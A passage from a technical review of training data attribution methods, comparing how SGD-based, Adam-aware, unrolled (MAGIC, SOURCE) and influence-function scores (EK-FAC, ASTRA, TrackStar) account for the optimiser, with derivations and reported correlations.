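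Wang and colleagues list using SGD as a proxy for Adam among their method's limitations, but write that the proxy "has proved to be effective in our experiment". They compared scores with the measured effects of removing examples only on a small network trained with SGD, so that comparison does not test the proxy.

At least one of their findings may depend on it. In the Pythia run, examples from the start of training had unusually high influence on the final model. They attribute this to large early gradients, which cause large parameter updates. Under Adam, a larger gradient doesn't produce a proportionally larger update, so an optimiser-aware method might find that these early examples had less influence.

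### Unrolling AdamW

Deng and colleagues derive the corresponding method for AdamW, called AdamW-influence. They start by gradually removing the example from the batch gradient, as in their formula for the immediate effect, and then follow the resulting change through later steps. They can't start from a shift in the parameters, as the SGD derivation does, because the example also contributed to both running averages.

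This gives starting values for three vectors: the changes in the parameters, the first moment and the second moment. Together they are three times as long as the parameter vector. At each later step k, the batch gradient changes by HₖΔθₖ, because the data are the same and only the parameters differ. Leaving out the bias corrections, the three changes develop as follows, with products taken entry by entry where two vectors meet:

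Δmₖ = β₁Δmₖ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)HₖΔθₖ

Δvₖ = β₂Δvₖ₋₁ + 2(1 − β₂)gₖHₖΔθₖ

Δθₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηₖλ)Δθₖ − ηₖ(DₖΔmₖ − SₖΔvₖ)

Here gₖ is the batch gradient, and Sₖ is the diagonal matrix with entries m/(2√v(√v + ε)²), which measures how strongly Adam's step responds to a change in v. Substituting the first two equations into the third gives a transition matrix Aₖ that maps all three changes from one step to the next. In the table, each row corresponds to a new value, and each column shows the contribution from an old one.

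| New value | From Δθₖ | From Δmₖ₋₁ | From Δvₖ₋₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δθₖ₊₁ | (1 − ηλ)I − η(1 − β₁)DH + 2η(1 − β₂)S diag(g)H | −ηβ₁D | ηβ₂S |
| Δmₖ | (1 − β₁)H | β₁I | 0 |
| Δvₖ | 2(1 − β₂) diag(g)H | 0 | β₂I |

The H terms are all in the first column because only a change in the parameters can alter a later gradient. The entries β₁I and β₂I determine how much of a change in each average persists to the next step. The other two entries in the top row give the effect of these changes on the parameters. The change in m affects the parameters over several steps, and the change in v partly offsets that effect.

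Multiplying the transition matrices from the last step back to step t + 1 gives the example's effect on the final parameters. Deng and colleagues store this product in a summary matrix W, which has one row and three columns per parameter. W starts as (I, 0, 0) because the query's loss depends on the final parameters and not on the final averages. Each backward step replaces W with WAₖ, where Aₖ uses the Gauss-Newton approximation for H. Multiplying W by an example's three starting changes gives its estimated effect on the final parameters, and the dot product of that effect with u is the example's score.

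Because the derivation is long, it helps to check it against a known case. With no weight decay, β₁ and β₂ at zero, D equal to the identity and S equal to zero, the transition matrix reduces to Hara and colleagues' factor I − ηH. The conditions on D and S are needed because, with only the β values set to zero, Adam would divide each gradient entry by its own size. If β₁ stays positive and the other conditions hold, the matrix gives the known formula for SGD with momentum.

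### Masks instead of projections

The summary matrix W is too large for a real network. For a single GPT-2 layer with 2.36 million weights, it would take about 67 terabytes in single precision. Someone who knows the queries in advance can keep one row per query instead, but a method that must handle any later query needs the full matrix, so it has to reduce the number of parameters.

Wang and colleagues can use random projection because their recurrence uses the training gradients only through their dot products with one another, which projection roughly preserves. LESS rescales each gradient once and then projects it. AdamW-influence, however, has to rescale the changes at every step with new values of D and S, which is impossible once a projection has mixed the parameters.

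Deng and colleagues instead use a random mask that keeps the same subset of parameters throughout the run, and they apply it to every gradient and both moments. One small mask gives noisy scores, so for GPT-2 and Llama they average the scores from ten masks.

Masking also weakens the estimated fading, and averaging doesn't correct this. The Gauss-Newton term depends on dot products between gradients. A mask that keeps a small fraction of the entries shrinks these products to about that fraction of their full size, whereas a suitably scaled projection preserves them. Keeping 512 of 2.36 million weights makes the products about 4,600 times smaller, so the scores contain almost none of the fading that comes from curvature. Deng and colleagues' algorithm uses fewer parameters but is otherwise the same, so it doesn't correct for this shrinkage. The bias should matter little in short runs at low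 learning rates, where there is little fading, but it could be serious in long ones.

For the same number of retained parameters, AdamW-influence needs three times as much memory as the SGD version for its summary matrix, and about three times as much computation. The final vector for each training example is the same size in both. The record of the training run grows only slightly, because per-example gradients take up most of it. With a batch of 32, each step stores the equivalent of 35 parameter-sized vectors instead of 33. Liu and colleagues include both methods in their library, so using AdamW-influence mainly requires more computing time.

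### The error that remains after matching the optimiser

AdamW-influence is still a first-order estimate. Deng and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and compared the estimated change in its final parameters with the change measured by retraining. The difference between the two accounted for most of the error that remained in the scores once the formula matched the optimiser. Numerical noise and the curvature of the query's own loss contributed little.

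The discrepancy grows with the learning rate and the number of steps remaining. A higher rate moves the two runs further apart at each step, which makes the straight-line approximation less accurate, and a longer run gives errors more steps to accumulate. For the same network, the rank correlation with TSLOO was 0.79 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ but 0.21 at 10⁻³. Near the end of the run, however, the method ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at both rates. Optimiser mismatch made up a larger share of the SGD version's error at low learning rates and near the end of training, so matching the optimiser helps most where first-order attribution is already fairly reliable.

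Deng and colleagues also derive an error proxy that needs no retraining. For each parameter i, it estimates the error that one step adds as roughly

ηₖ(‖Δθₖ‖²/√v̂ᵢ + (HₖΔθₖ)ᵢ²/v̂ᵢ)

and adds these errors up over the remaining steps. The first term reflects changes in the loss's curvature and would arise under other optimisers too. The second comes from the squared gradients in Adam's denominator. Both depend on the square of the estimated change, so an example with twice the estimated effect has about four times the error, and its relative error doubles. The examples with the highest scores may therefore be the ones that most need checking.

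Deng and colleagues tested the proxy only on two small digit-recognition networks, at two learning rates each. Its rank correlation with the measured error was between 0.83 and 0.89 across 4,992 training examples. Computing it takes one extra Hessian-vector product per step. The proxy leaves out constant factors and doesn't give the direction of the error, so it can flag unreliable scores but can't correct them.

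### Differentiating through the whole training run

AdamW-influence combines a first-order estimate with two further approximations, the Gauss-Newton matrix and the mask. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids those two approximations by differentiating through the entire training run. It gives each example a weight that multiplies its loss whenever the run uses it, with 1 for normal training and 0 for removal. It then computes the exact derivative of the query's final loss with respect to each of these example weights.

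The calculation starts with the query's gradient at the end of training and goes back through the recorded steps. At each step, automatic differentiation finds how the result depended on the weights of the batch's examples and on the previous state, which for Adam includes m and v. To save memory, the method keeps only a few states and recomputes the others as needed.

This takes three to five times as much computation as training the model and must be repeated for each query, so a thousand queries would take as much computation as several thousand training runs. Scoring the average loss over a whole test set takes far less, because the average counts as one query.

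Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by repeating the same training run without random subsets of the data and comparing the predicted losses with the measured ones. With 1% of the data removed, the rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B. The best existing method reached about 0.25 on the images, and existing methods did no better than chance on Gemma. But those methods aim to predict the average over many training runs, so testing them on one run puts them at a disadvantage. MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data are removed because its predictions are linear, even though it computes the derivative exactly.

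Gemma-2B and a third model, GPT-2, trained with Adam. The image classifier's settings are those of SGD with momentum. The language models' version of Adam had β₂ = 0.975 and an extra constant under the square root, so that the denominator was √(v̂ + ε_root) + ε. Without the constant, the derivative of √v̂ becomes infinite as v̂ approaches zero, and scores can blow up for parameters with little gradient history. (The Adam update printed in *MAGIC* has the two moments swapped.)

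The constant also changes the training. The value used for Gemma, 10⁻⁶, keeps every denominator at or above 0.001, so parameters with much smaller root second moments train almost as they would under SGD with momentum. MAGIC's accuracy on language models is therefore evidence about a smoothed form of Adam, which differs more from the usual form when gradients are smaller.

### Many queries and long runs

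Researchers have since tried to share MAGIC's computation across many queries. Because differentiation is linear, a backward pass that starts from a weighted sum of query gradients returns the same weighted sum of the queries' scores. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) uses a few such sums to estimate each query's scores. Each backward pass needs an additional forward pass. The table shows the rank correlation for 500 queries when 1% of the data is removed.

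| Backward passes | Image classifier | GPT-2-style language model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

Using a fifth of the backward passes gives about half of MAGIC's correlation. The scores for different queries are evidently too dissimilar for a few sums to capture, so scoring many separate queries accurately still takes a lot of compute.

Long runs can also make the scores overflow. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to a language model with 86 million parameters, trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. The running derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step as the calculation went back through 30,518 steps. That growth compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and single precision can't represent numbers above about 3 × 10³⁸, so almost 45% of the scores overflowed.

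Clipping the running derivative kept the scores finite but did not make them accurate. Their rank correlations with the retraining results were 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs, which is close to chance for the 12 subsets tested.

MAGIC worked much better over short stretches of training that started from a saved checkpoint. In a model with 152 million parameters, the median correlation over 100 steps ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 across four stages of learning. In the smaller model, with batches of 256 text blocks, it was 0.57 to 0.94 over 100 steps but fell to 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. At the growth rate from the full run, the derivative would grow only about sixfold in 400 steps, so overflow can't explain this decline. More likely, the straight-line prediction had already failed, which would fit Deng and colleagues' finding about the number of remaining steps.

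On six of these short stretches, Lee and colleagues also tested a plain gradient dot product at the starting checkpoint. Its correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.21, compared with 0.57 to 0.99 for MAGIC. The dot product leaves out both Adam's update and everything that happens afterwards, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the optimiser.

Increasing ε_root was not a workable fix for the overflow. Even over a short stretch of training, a value of zero gave unusable scores, while 10⁻⁶ gave a correlation of 0.96. But in full training runs, values of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² stopped the model from learning arithmetic at all.

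### Unrolling Muon

Some newer optimisers, such as Muon, don't rescale each parameter separately. Muon adjusts the momentum matrix for each weight matrix so that the momentum matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions, become roughly equal. Every entry of the update then depends on every entry of the momentum. The diagonal matrices D and S can't represent this dependence, and random masks don't work either, because removing some entries changes the update for the rest.

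Automatic differentiation doesn't need a diagonal update, so MAGIC can handle Muon if each operation is smooth enough. Lee and colleagues tried one short stretch with Muon on the smaller model and found a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for AdamW at the same batch size. One stretch is too little evidence to show that Muon is harder to attribute, but it shows that unrolling can work for an optimiser that mixes parameters.

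Lee and colleagues also compared the scores that the same text blocks received under AdamW and Muon. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.005. The correlation was also only 0.09 between runs with different batch sizes, and 0.00 to 0.08 between runs that differed only in their random seed, so the low agreement is little evidence of an effect specific to Muon. Broader patterns were much more stable. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

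## Influence functions, and when the optimiser cancels out

Unrolling needs a detailed record of the training run, whereas influence functions need only the final model and the training data. Koh and Liang brought influence functions from robust statistics to deep learning in 2017. Their formula contains no learning rate, batch order or optimiser. The difference between Adam and SGD is nearly irrelevant for a model that has settled at a unique minimum of its loss, but few large networks do.

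### Why the formula contains no optimiser

Let J(θ) be the average loss over the N training examples, and suppose that J has a single minimum. One can remove example z gradually by minimising

J(θ) − (s/N) ℓ(θ, z)

where s = 0 keeps the example and s = 1 removes it. The gradient is zero at the minimum, so

∇J(θ) − (s/N) ∇ℓ(θ, z) = 0

The minimum moves as s increases, and this equation holds all along its path. Differentiating at s = 0 gives H dθ/ds = g/N, where H is the Hessian of J and g is the gradient of z, both at the original minimum. Removing the example therefore shifts the parameters by about H⁻¹g/N and raises the query's loss by about

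(1/N) u · H⁻¹g

where u is the query's gradient. This is the influence function, and it is positive for helpful examples. It divides by the curvature because the remaining data hold the parameters in place more firmly in steep directions than in flat ones.

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, the loss on a data point x is ½(θ − x)², and the data are 1, 2, 3 and 6. The minimum is the mean, 3, and removing the 6 moves it to 2. Any optimiser that converges reaches these same values. The curvature is 1 and the gradient of the removed point is 3 − 6 = −3, so the influence function predicts a shift of −3/4 = −0.75 instead of −1. This first-order error shrinks as the dataset grows, and with 1,000 points the prediction would be 99.9% of the true shift.

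AdamW is an exception even at convergence, because its weight decay is not part of the loss. If its rescaling factors D stay fixed, AdamW settles where the decay balances the gradient step, at λθ + D∇J(θ) = 0. Differentiating this condition gives a shift of (H + λD⁻¹)⁻¹g/N, where the entries of D⁻¹ are Adam's denominators, √v̂ + ε. With λ = 0.1 and a denominator of 10⁻⁵, the extra term λD⁻¹ is 10⁻⁶, so it matters only where the loss has very little curvature.

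### What remains of the optimiser after K steps

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, derive a formula that connects influence functions to unrolling. A simplified version assumes a quadratic loss, so that H is constant, and steps that use the full dataset and a fixed preconditioner P:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηP∇J(θₖ)

Setting P to the identity matrix I gives gradient descent, and setting it to D gives Adam with fixed denominators and no momentum. Let Δₖ be the parameters of a run without the example minus those of the original run, and treat the example's gradient g as constant. To first order,

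Δₖ₊₁ = (I − ηPH)Δₖ + ηPg/N

Both runs start from the same parameters, so after K steps the shift is

(1/N) [I + (I − ηPH) + … + (I − ηPH)ᴷ⁻¹] ηPg

The bracket is a geometric series with the sum (I − (I − ηPH)ᴷ)(ηPH)⁻¹. Since (ηPH)⁻¹ = H⁻¹(ηP)⁻¹, its last factor cancels the ηP in front of g, which leaves

(1/N) (I − (I − ηPH)ᴷ) H⁻¹g

The preconditioner P now appears only in the power (I − ηPH)ᴷ. In a direction where training has converged, this power is close to zero and the shift is H⁻¹g/N, as in the influence function, so the optimiser cancels out. In a direction where the parameters have barely moved towards their minimum, the power is about I − ηKPH and the shift is ηKPg/N, which still depends on the optimiser.

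The table gives the share of the final shift that a run completes in a direction with a single curvature value, for η = 0.1 and K = 100.

| Curvature | Final shift, in units of g/N | Share completed with P = 1 | Share completed with P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99997 | 0.994 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.634 | 0.394 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.00995 | 0.00499 |

Halving P barely changes the shift in the steep direction (curvature 1), but it halves the shift in the flat direction (curvature 0.001). The flat direction can also matter more for the score. The influence function predicts a shift of 1,000 units there. With P = 1, training completes only about 1% of that, but the resulting 9.95 units are still about ten times the shift in the steep direction.

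A direction that has barely moved contributes ηK u · g when P = I, which is TracIn's dot product, and ηK u · Dg when P = D, which is the rescaled score. The SGD-based dot product is therefore the short-run limit for SGD only, while the influence function is the long-run limit for all the optimisers. The change between the two limits happens at a curvature of roughly 1/(ηKP).

### How deep networks break the assumptions

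The optimiser cancels out only if the loss has a unique minimum. Suppose a model predicts θ₁ + θ₂ and has one training example, with a target of 1 and a squared-error loss. Every pair of parameters that adds up to 1 is a minimum. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent ends at (0.5, 0.5). If a preconditioner multiplies the second parameter's gradient by 4, training ends at (0.2, 0.8) instead. Without the example, both parameters would stay at zero. For a query whose prediction is θ₂, the example's effect is therefore 0.5 with plain gradient descent and 0.8 with the preconditioner, even though both runs have converged. The influence function is undefined here because H has no inverse.

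Large networks have many minima, and Adam and SGD can reach different ones. When they do, the same influence function formula gives different scores, because u, H and g all depend on the final parameters.

Training for most large networks also stops before reaching a minimum. Bae and colleagues tested the effect of stopping early by corrupting 30% of the targets in two datasets and training for only three passes. Influence functions predicted the results of retraining less well than TracIn did, although they had done better on models trained for longer. In linear models, the scores correlated strongly with the results of retraining when Bae and colleagues used the exact minimum for both. This suggests that much of the error comes from stopping before convergence rather than from the first-order approximation.

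Adam's preconditioner also changes from step to step, which rules out a formula with a single matrix power but doesn't by itself prevent the cancellation. For a quadratic loss with a unique minimum, each step multiplies the gap between the current shift and H⁻¹g/N by I − ηPₖH, so the gap still shrinks to zero if every factor reduces it. Removing an example also changes the preconditioner, but that change has no effect at the minimum, where the gradient is zero. The changing preconditioner matters mainly in directions where the parameters are still moving when training stops.

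### SOURCE divides the run into segments

Bae and colleagues' method, SOURCE, applies the K-step formula to real training runs. It divides a run into a few segments and treats the Hessian, the learning rate, the preconditioner and the example's average gradient ḡ as constant within each. For a segment of K steps, it computes

r = (I − exp(−ηKPH)) H⁻¹ḡ

S = exp(−ηKPH)

The matrix exponential replaces the power (I − ηPH)ᴷ. The vector r is the shift that arises during the segment, and S is the part of an earlier shift that survives it. With three segments, the estimated shift in the final parameters is

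(r₃ + S₃r₂ + S₃S₂r₁)/N

SOURCE needs only a few checkpoints, and Bae and colleagues used six in most experiments. It estimates an example's average effect over random batch orders, so its target is closer to leave-one-out than to TSLOO. It does not account for the example's effect on Adam's second moment.

A further approximation shows what the optimiser does in this formula:

r ≈ (H + P⁻¹/(ηK))⁻¹ḡ

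For a single direction with P = 1, this is at most about 23% below the value it replaces. The extra term is a form of damping, a positive quantity that researchers add to the Hessian so that they can invert it, usually λI with λ chosen by hand. According to this formula, the right damping for SGD is I/(ηK), while for Adam it is proportional to each parameter's denominator. Parameters with large gradients need more damping under Adam because Adam has moved them less.

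The usual λI therefore assumes SGD, although the formula appears not to depend on the optimiser. This assumption makes no difference where the curvature is much larger than the damping, but where the curvature is much smaller, the score becomes u · g/λ, an ordinary SGD-based dot product. In the earlier two-parameter example with root second moments of 10 and 0.1, if both directions were nearly flat, training example A would get a positive score with SGD's damping and a negative one with Adam's. Anyone with a saved copy of v can correct this by replacing the single λ with λ(√v̂ + ε) for each parameter.

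The practical version of SOURCE for AdamW is rougher. Bae and colleagues' curvature approximation makes the exponential hard to compute once P is involved, so they use a diagonal Hessian in the exponential and keep the fuller approximation for H⁻¹ḡ. The two may disagree. With ηK = 10 and P = 1, a direction with a true curvature of 0.001 should shift by 9.95ḡ. If the diagonal Hessian gives 0.01 instead, the result is about 95ḡ, because the small curvature in H⁻¹ no longer cancels with the curvature in the exponential.

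Bae and colleagues used AdamW to train three versions of BERT for text classification and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. With scores from one training run, SOURCE had a higher linear datamodeling score than every competing method on all four models. The comparison doesn't isolate the optimiser correction, because SOURCE also differs from the other methods in its use of segments and its treatment of curvature. Nobody has published results comparing SOURCE with Adam's P to SOURCE with P = I in these experiments.

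The detailed numbers come from an image classifier trained with SGD and momentum. The linear datamodeling scores below use random halves of the data.

| Method | Scores from one model | Average over ten models |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence function | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Part of SOURCE's advantage may come from stronger damping. The influence functions in this comparison used a damping of only 10⁻⁸, whereas SOURCE's formula implies about 0.005 for each of the three segments.

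### EK-FAC and ASTRA improve the curvature estimate

A network with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, so it is too large to store or invert. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) handles each layer separately. As in the ghost dot product, an example's gradient for a layer comes from the layer's input vector x and the gradient δ of the layer's output. EK-FAC records how the entries vary together within x and within δ, and assumes that x and δ are independent. For a GPT-2 layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, it stores these statistics in two matrices with about 10 million entries in total, whereas the layer's full Hessian has 5.6 trillion. EK-FAC then finds the eigenvectors of the two matrices and measures the curvature along each pairing of an eigenvector from one with an eigenvector from the other.

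According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to scale influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The survey also describes work by Ruis and colleagues, who used influence scores to argue that language models learn to reason from documents that demonstrate procedures.

EK-FAC makes no assumption about the optimiser. It estimates the curvature at the final parameters, and the optimiser affects this estimate only through those parameters and the damping. Its errors come from ignoring interactions between layers and from assuming that a layer's inputs x and backpropagated gradients δ are independent. Convolutional layers also need further assumptions.

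Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, remove these errors with an iterative method called ASTRA. To compute an influence score, one needs the vector w that solves (G + λI)w = u, where G is the Gauss-Newton approximation to H. The older approach starts with a guess and repeatedly corrects it:

w ← w − α((G + λI)w − u)

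The step size α has to be small enough for the steepest direction, so flat directions can take thousands of iterations to converge. ASTRA starts from EK-FAC's estimate and multiplies each correction by EK-FAC's approximate inverse, which makes progress more even across directions. ASTRA usually converges in fewer than 200 iterations.

This is the same cancellation as in training. The iteration stops changing only when (G + λI)w = u, so multiplying the corrections by a different matrix changes how fast the iteration converges but not the final answer. Stopping the older method after J iterations adds a damping of about 1/(αJ), which is similar to the effect of stopping training early.

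With ASTRA, influence functions reached a linear datamodeling score of around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging over several models often raised this to 0.6. For a convolutional image classifier, the averaged score rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with ASTRA. Earlier doubts about influence functions were therefore partly due to poor approximations to H⁻¹u.

Wang and colleagues also tested which directions matter by keeping only those with curvature above various thresholds, from 0.1 down to 0.00001, on two small image datasets. Discarding the flatter directions made the scores much less accurate. Training is least likely to have converged in these flatter directions, so the choice of optimiser is most likely to matter there. But the models were trained using SGD with momentum, so the experiment doesn't measure the error from ignoring Adam.

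Only one of the seven settings, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, used AdamW. Its damping illustrates how much Adam changes the scale. Training took 1,746 steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, so the SGD rule 1/(ηK) gives about 57 for a third of the run. Wang and colleagues list a damping of 0.011, about 5,000 times smaller. Adam's formula would give that value if a typical denominator were 2 × 10⁻⁴, so the listed figure presumably includes some adjustment for Adam. But their formulas add the same damping to every parameter, which keeps the SGD assumption about relative scale across parameters.

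The GPT-2 scores cover only the feed-forward layers, and Bae and colleagues also leave out the embedding layers, so neither comparison includes the embedding rows for rare tokens.

### TrackStar uses Adam-like statistics as curvature

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, use the optimiser's second moments in a different way from LESS. Their method, TrackStar, divides both the training gradient and the query's gradient by √v, then compresses them with a random projection. It multiplies the results by R^(−1/2), a curvature correction described below, and takes their cosine. Without the projection, R and the cosine, the score is

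Σ (uᵢ/√vᵢ)(gᵢ/√vᵢ) = Σ uᵢgᵢ/vᵢ

Adam's step rescales only the training gradient, which gives Σ uᵢgᵢ/√vᵢ. The difference can change how examples rank. We can see this by comparing example B with a new example C, again using the query gradient (1, 1) and root second moments (10, 0.1).

| Training example | Gradient | No rescaling | Weights 1/√v | Weights 1/v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 5.1 | 50.01 |
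| C | (60, 0) | 60 | 6 | 0.6 |

C ranks first with Adam's weights but last with TrackStar's.

Weighting by 1/v makes sense because v roughly estimates curvature. For a language model's usual loss, a parameter's average squared gradient equals its Gauss-Newton curvature if we sample the next token from the model's own predictions. If those predictions match the data well, the real tokens give a similar value, so v is a rough estimate of the Hessian's diagonal. Dividing by v then approximates u · H⁻¹g, ignoring all interactions between parameters.

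Changing a parameter's units confirms the difference. If the change makes its gradients ten times as large, uᵢgᵢ and vᵢ both grow a hundredfold, so uᵢgᵢ/vᵢ stays the same. The effect of removing an example at a unique minimum doesn't depend on units either. But uᵢgᵢ/√vᵢ grows tenfold, because the size of Adam's step depends on the parameters' scale.

The estimate is crude because v comes from the gradients of batches, not of single examples. If the gradients are independent noise, averaging over a batch shrinks every vᵢ by a factor of the batch size, which doesn't affect the ranking. But if some parameters have steadier gradients than others, the shrinkage is uneven and does affect the ranking. TrackStar also takes its second moments from Adafactor, which stores them less precisely than Adam does.

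Chang and colleagues argue for using v because it approximates the curvature and makes the score more faithful to how the model trained. Only the curvature argument fits a formula that divides both gradients. TrackStar is therefore closer to an influence function than to an optimiser-aware score of one training step.

### What the correction adds in practice

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens of web text. Their queries were 5,415 facts, such as the country in which a college is located, and the methods searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for the most influential ones. Two measures rated the results:

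- The mean reciprocal rank is high if a sentence that states the fact comes near the top of the ranking.
- The tail-patch score is the average rise in the probability of the correct answer after one further training step on a sentence, over the ten highest-ranked sentences.

The matrix R in TrackStar describes how the entries of the compressed gradients vary together, so it provides a second curvature correction. The full method estimates R partly from the queries, to reduce the weight of features that all the queries share, such as the wording of the question.

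| Version | Mean reciprocal rank | Tail-patch score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.064 | 0.35 |
| Cosine | 0.266 | 0.65 |
| Cosine, v | 0.300 | 0.71 |
| Cosine, R | 0.290 | 0.85 |
| Cosine, v and R | 0.295 | 0.87 |
| Full TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90 |

Adding v to the cosine raised the tail-patch score by 0.06 points without R, but by only 0.02 with it. The smaller gain is expected if both corrections estimate curvature. Switching from a dot product to a cosine made a much larger difference of 0.30 points.

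The experiment doesn't show how much Adam's own rescaling would help, because none of the versions divides only the training gradient by √v. Chang and colleagues say the version with the cosine and v corresponds to LESS, but LESS leaves the query's gradient raw and includes momentum. The lack of a version with Adam's own rescaling matters particularly for the tail-patch score, because that score measures, to first order, the effect of one optimiser step, and the natural prediction would use that step's scaling. The gradients also exclude the token embedding layer, which may make any difference look smaller.

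### How well final-model scores hold up

An influential example need not look relevant. BM25, a standard text search method that doesn't use the model, was better than TrackStar at finding the sentences that the dataset lists as stating the fact, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.592 compared with 0.365. But the sentences BM25 retrieved raised the probability of the correct answer by only 0.41 percentage points, compared with 0.90 for TrackStar's. The listed sentences themselves raised it by only 0.52 points. Many of the examples TrackStar retrieved from the web text matched only part of the query, such as a first name, and may have taught the model which answers are common.

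This makes it difficult to judge attribution by reading the top results. *Under the Influence* (2026) criticises earlier pre-training studies for not checking whether high-scoring examples have the property the query is meant to test. For instance, a query about grammar might retrieve sentences on the same topic because topic and grammar happen to coincide in the data. The study evaluates several influence approximations in a controlled setting and provides a 10-billion-token corpus labelled for grammatical structure. Such a test can show whether a method finds the intended property, but Chang and colleagues' results suggest that an example without that property may still have changed the model.

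The number of candidates also matters. TRAK, an influence method that compresses gradients by random projection, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 with about 300 candidates per fact. With all 19.6 million sentences as candidates, its score fell to 0.001, and training on the sentences it selected slightly lowered the probability of the correct answer.

Some errors come from using only the final model. Once a model has learned a fact well, examples that state it have small gradients, so a score at the final checkpoint can miss the documents the model learned it from. Chang and colleagues suggest this is one reason TrackStar found fewer relevant passages for the most common facts. Scoring at earlier checkpoints can recover a gradient that has vanished by the end of training, which rescaling by the optimiser can't do.

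Retraining is a more direct test, but it is noisy for single examples. In Bae and colleagues' experiments, the correlations of all methods fell sharply when only one example was left out. For language models, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of reweighting or filtering the data. Ignoring Adam could be one cause, along with poor curvature estimates, many minima and incomplete training. Separating Adam's effect from the others requires a comparison in which only the optimiser in the formula changes.

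## How well SGD-based scores match measured effects under Adam

"SGD proxy" can refer to two shortcuts. A developer can record the gradients from an Adam training run and put them into the SGD formula, so that only the formula differs from Adam's. Or the developer can train another model with SGD, score the data on that run and apply the scores to the Adam-trained model. The gradients then differ too, because the two runs pass through different parameters.

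Ding and colleagues measured both, with very different results.

| What they compared | Runs | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining-based Shapley values under SGD and under Adam | Separate | 0.06 |
| In-run scores from an SGD run and from an Adam run | Separate | 0.11 |
| SGD formula and explicit one-step Adam updates | One Adam run | 0.84 |
| Adam-aware formula and explicit one-step Adam updates | One Adam run | 0.999 |

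The 0.11 correlation that Ding and colleagues report is probably between independent training runs, as the body of their paper says, because that would explain how the SGD formula could also reach 0.84. The abstract instead describes it as the correlation between SGD-based proxies and "true contributions under Adam", which sounds like a test of the SGD formula on an Adam run. The introduction gives about 0.74 for the SGD formula instead of 0.84, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Either figure is a far better estimate of the error from using the wrong formula than 0.11 is.

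### What a low correlation between runs means

To compute the retraining-based values, Ding and colleagues trained the same kind of model on many random subsets of the same data, once with SGD and once with Adam. The rank correlation between the SGD and Adam values was 0.05, and Pearson's r was about as low. They conclude that an example's value depends on the optimiser.

That conclusion needs a baseline, namely the correlation between two sets of values that both come from Adam but use different random seeds. Neither version of the paper reports one. Without it, one can't tell how much of the disagreement is noise. Suppose that repeated estimates correlate at r_A under Adam and at r_S under SGD. If the noise is independent, the correlation between the optimisers is

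observed r = true r × √(r_A × r_S)

If both repeat correlations were 0.9, the observed correlation of 0.058 would imply a true correlation of 0.064, and switching optimisers would almost completely change which examples matter. If both were 0.1, the true correlation would be 0.58, and noise would explain most of the disagreement.

Wang and colleagues list instability among the main weaknesses of retraining-based Shapley values, since random batches add noise and the values can vary considerably between runs on the same data. This is a reason to expect low correlations between repeats. As a made-up example, suppose the true contributions of single examples vary by about 0.0001 in the query's loss, and a change of seed alone shifts the loss by about 0.01. Even after averaging 1,000 measured contributions per example, two repeats with the same optimiser would correlate at only about 0.05.

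Wang and colleagues also point out that retraining-based values describe an example's average contribution to a learning procedure, not its contribution to one particular model. So even perfectly precise values would not show whether the SGD formula is wrong for a given Adam run.

In-run scores avoid the sampling noise, because the same recorded run always gives the same scores, but another run gives different ones. When Lee and colleagues changed only the seed, their rankings were almost unrelated. They used a different attribution method and model, so their results can't serve as the missing baseline, but they show that the agreement between two Adam runs might be no higher than 0.11. The Adam-aware scores also contain the history term from momentum, which can lower the agreement between runs even if the examples' own contributions are similar.

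These results are a good reason not to transfer scores for individual examples from an SGD run to an Adam-trained model, but they don't establish that the change of optimiser causes the disagreement. If scores from two Adam runs agree no better, transferring scores between Adam runs is just as unreliable.

### The SGD formula within one Adam run

Measuring effects within one run avoids differences between runs. Ding and colleagues applied explicit Adam updates for individual training examples, measured how each update changed the validation loss, and compared these changes with the scores from both formulas.

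A correlation of 0.84 is low enough to affect which examples are selected. If scores and effects followed a joint normal distribution, the top 5% of examples by score would include only about 54% of the top 5% by effect.

The Adam-aware formula's result of 0.999 mainly confirms that the loss is almost linear over one step, because the formula is a first-order approximation of the same one-step update that serves as the reference. The comparison doesn't test whether the score predicts an example's effect on the finished model.

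The comparison may also be slightly unfair to the SGD formula. If the comparison pools examples from several steps, the history term varies between them, and only the Adam-aware formula includes that term. If the SGD scores correlate at 0.95 with the examples' own contributions, a history term that is unrelated to those scores and has 28% as much variance as the contributions would lower the correlation to 0.84.

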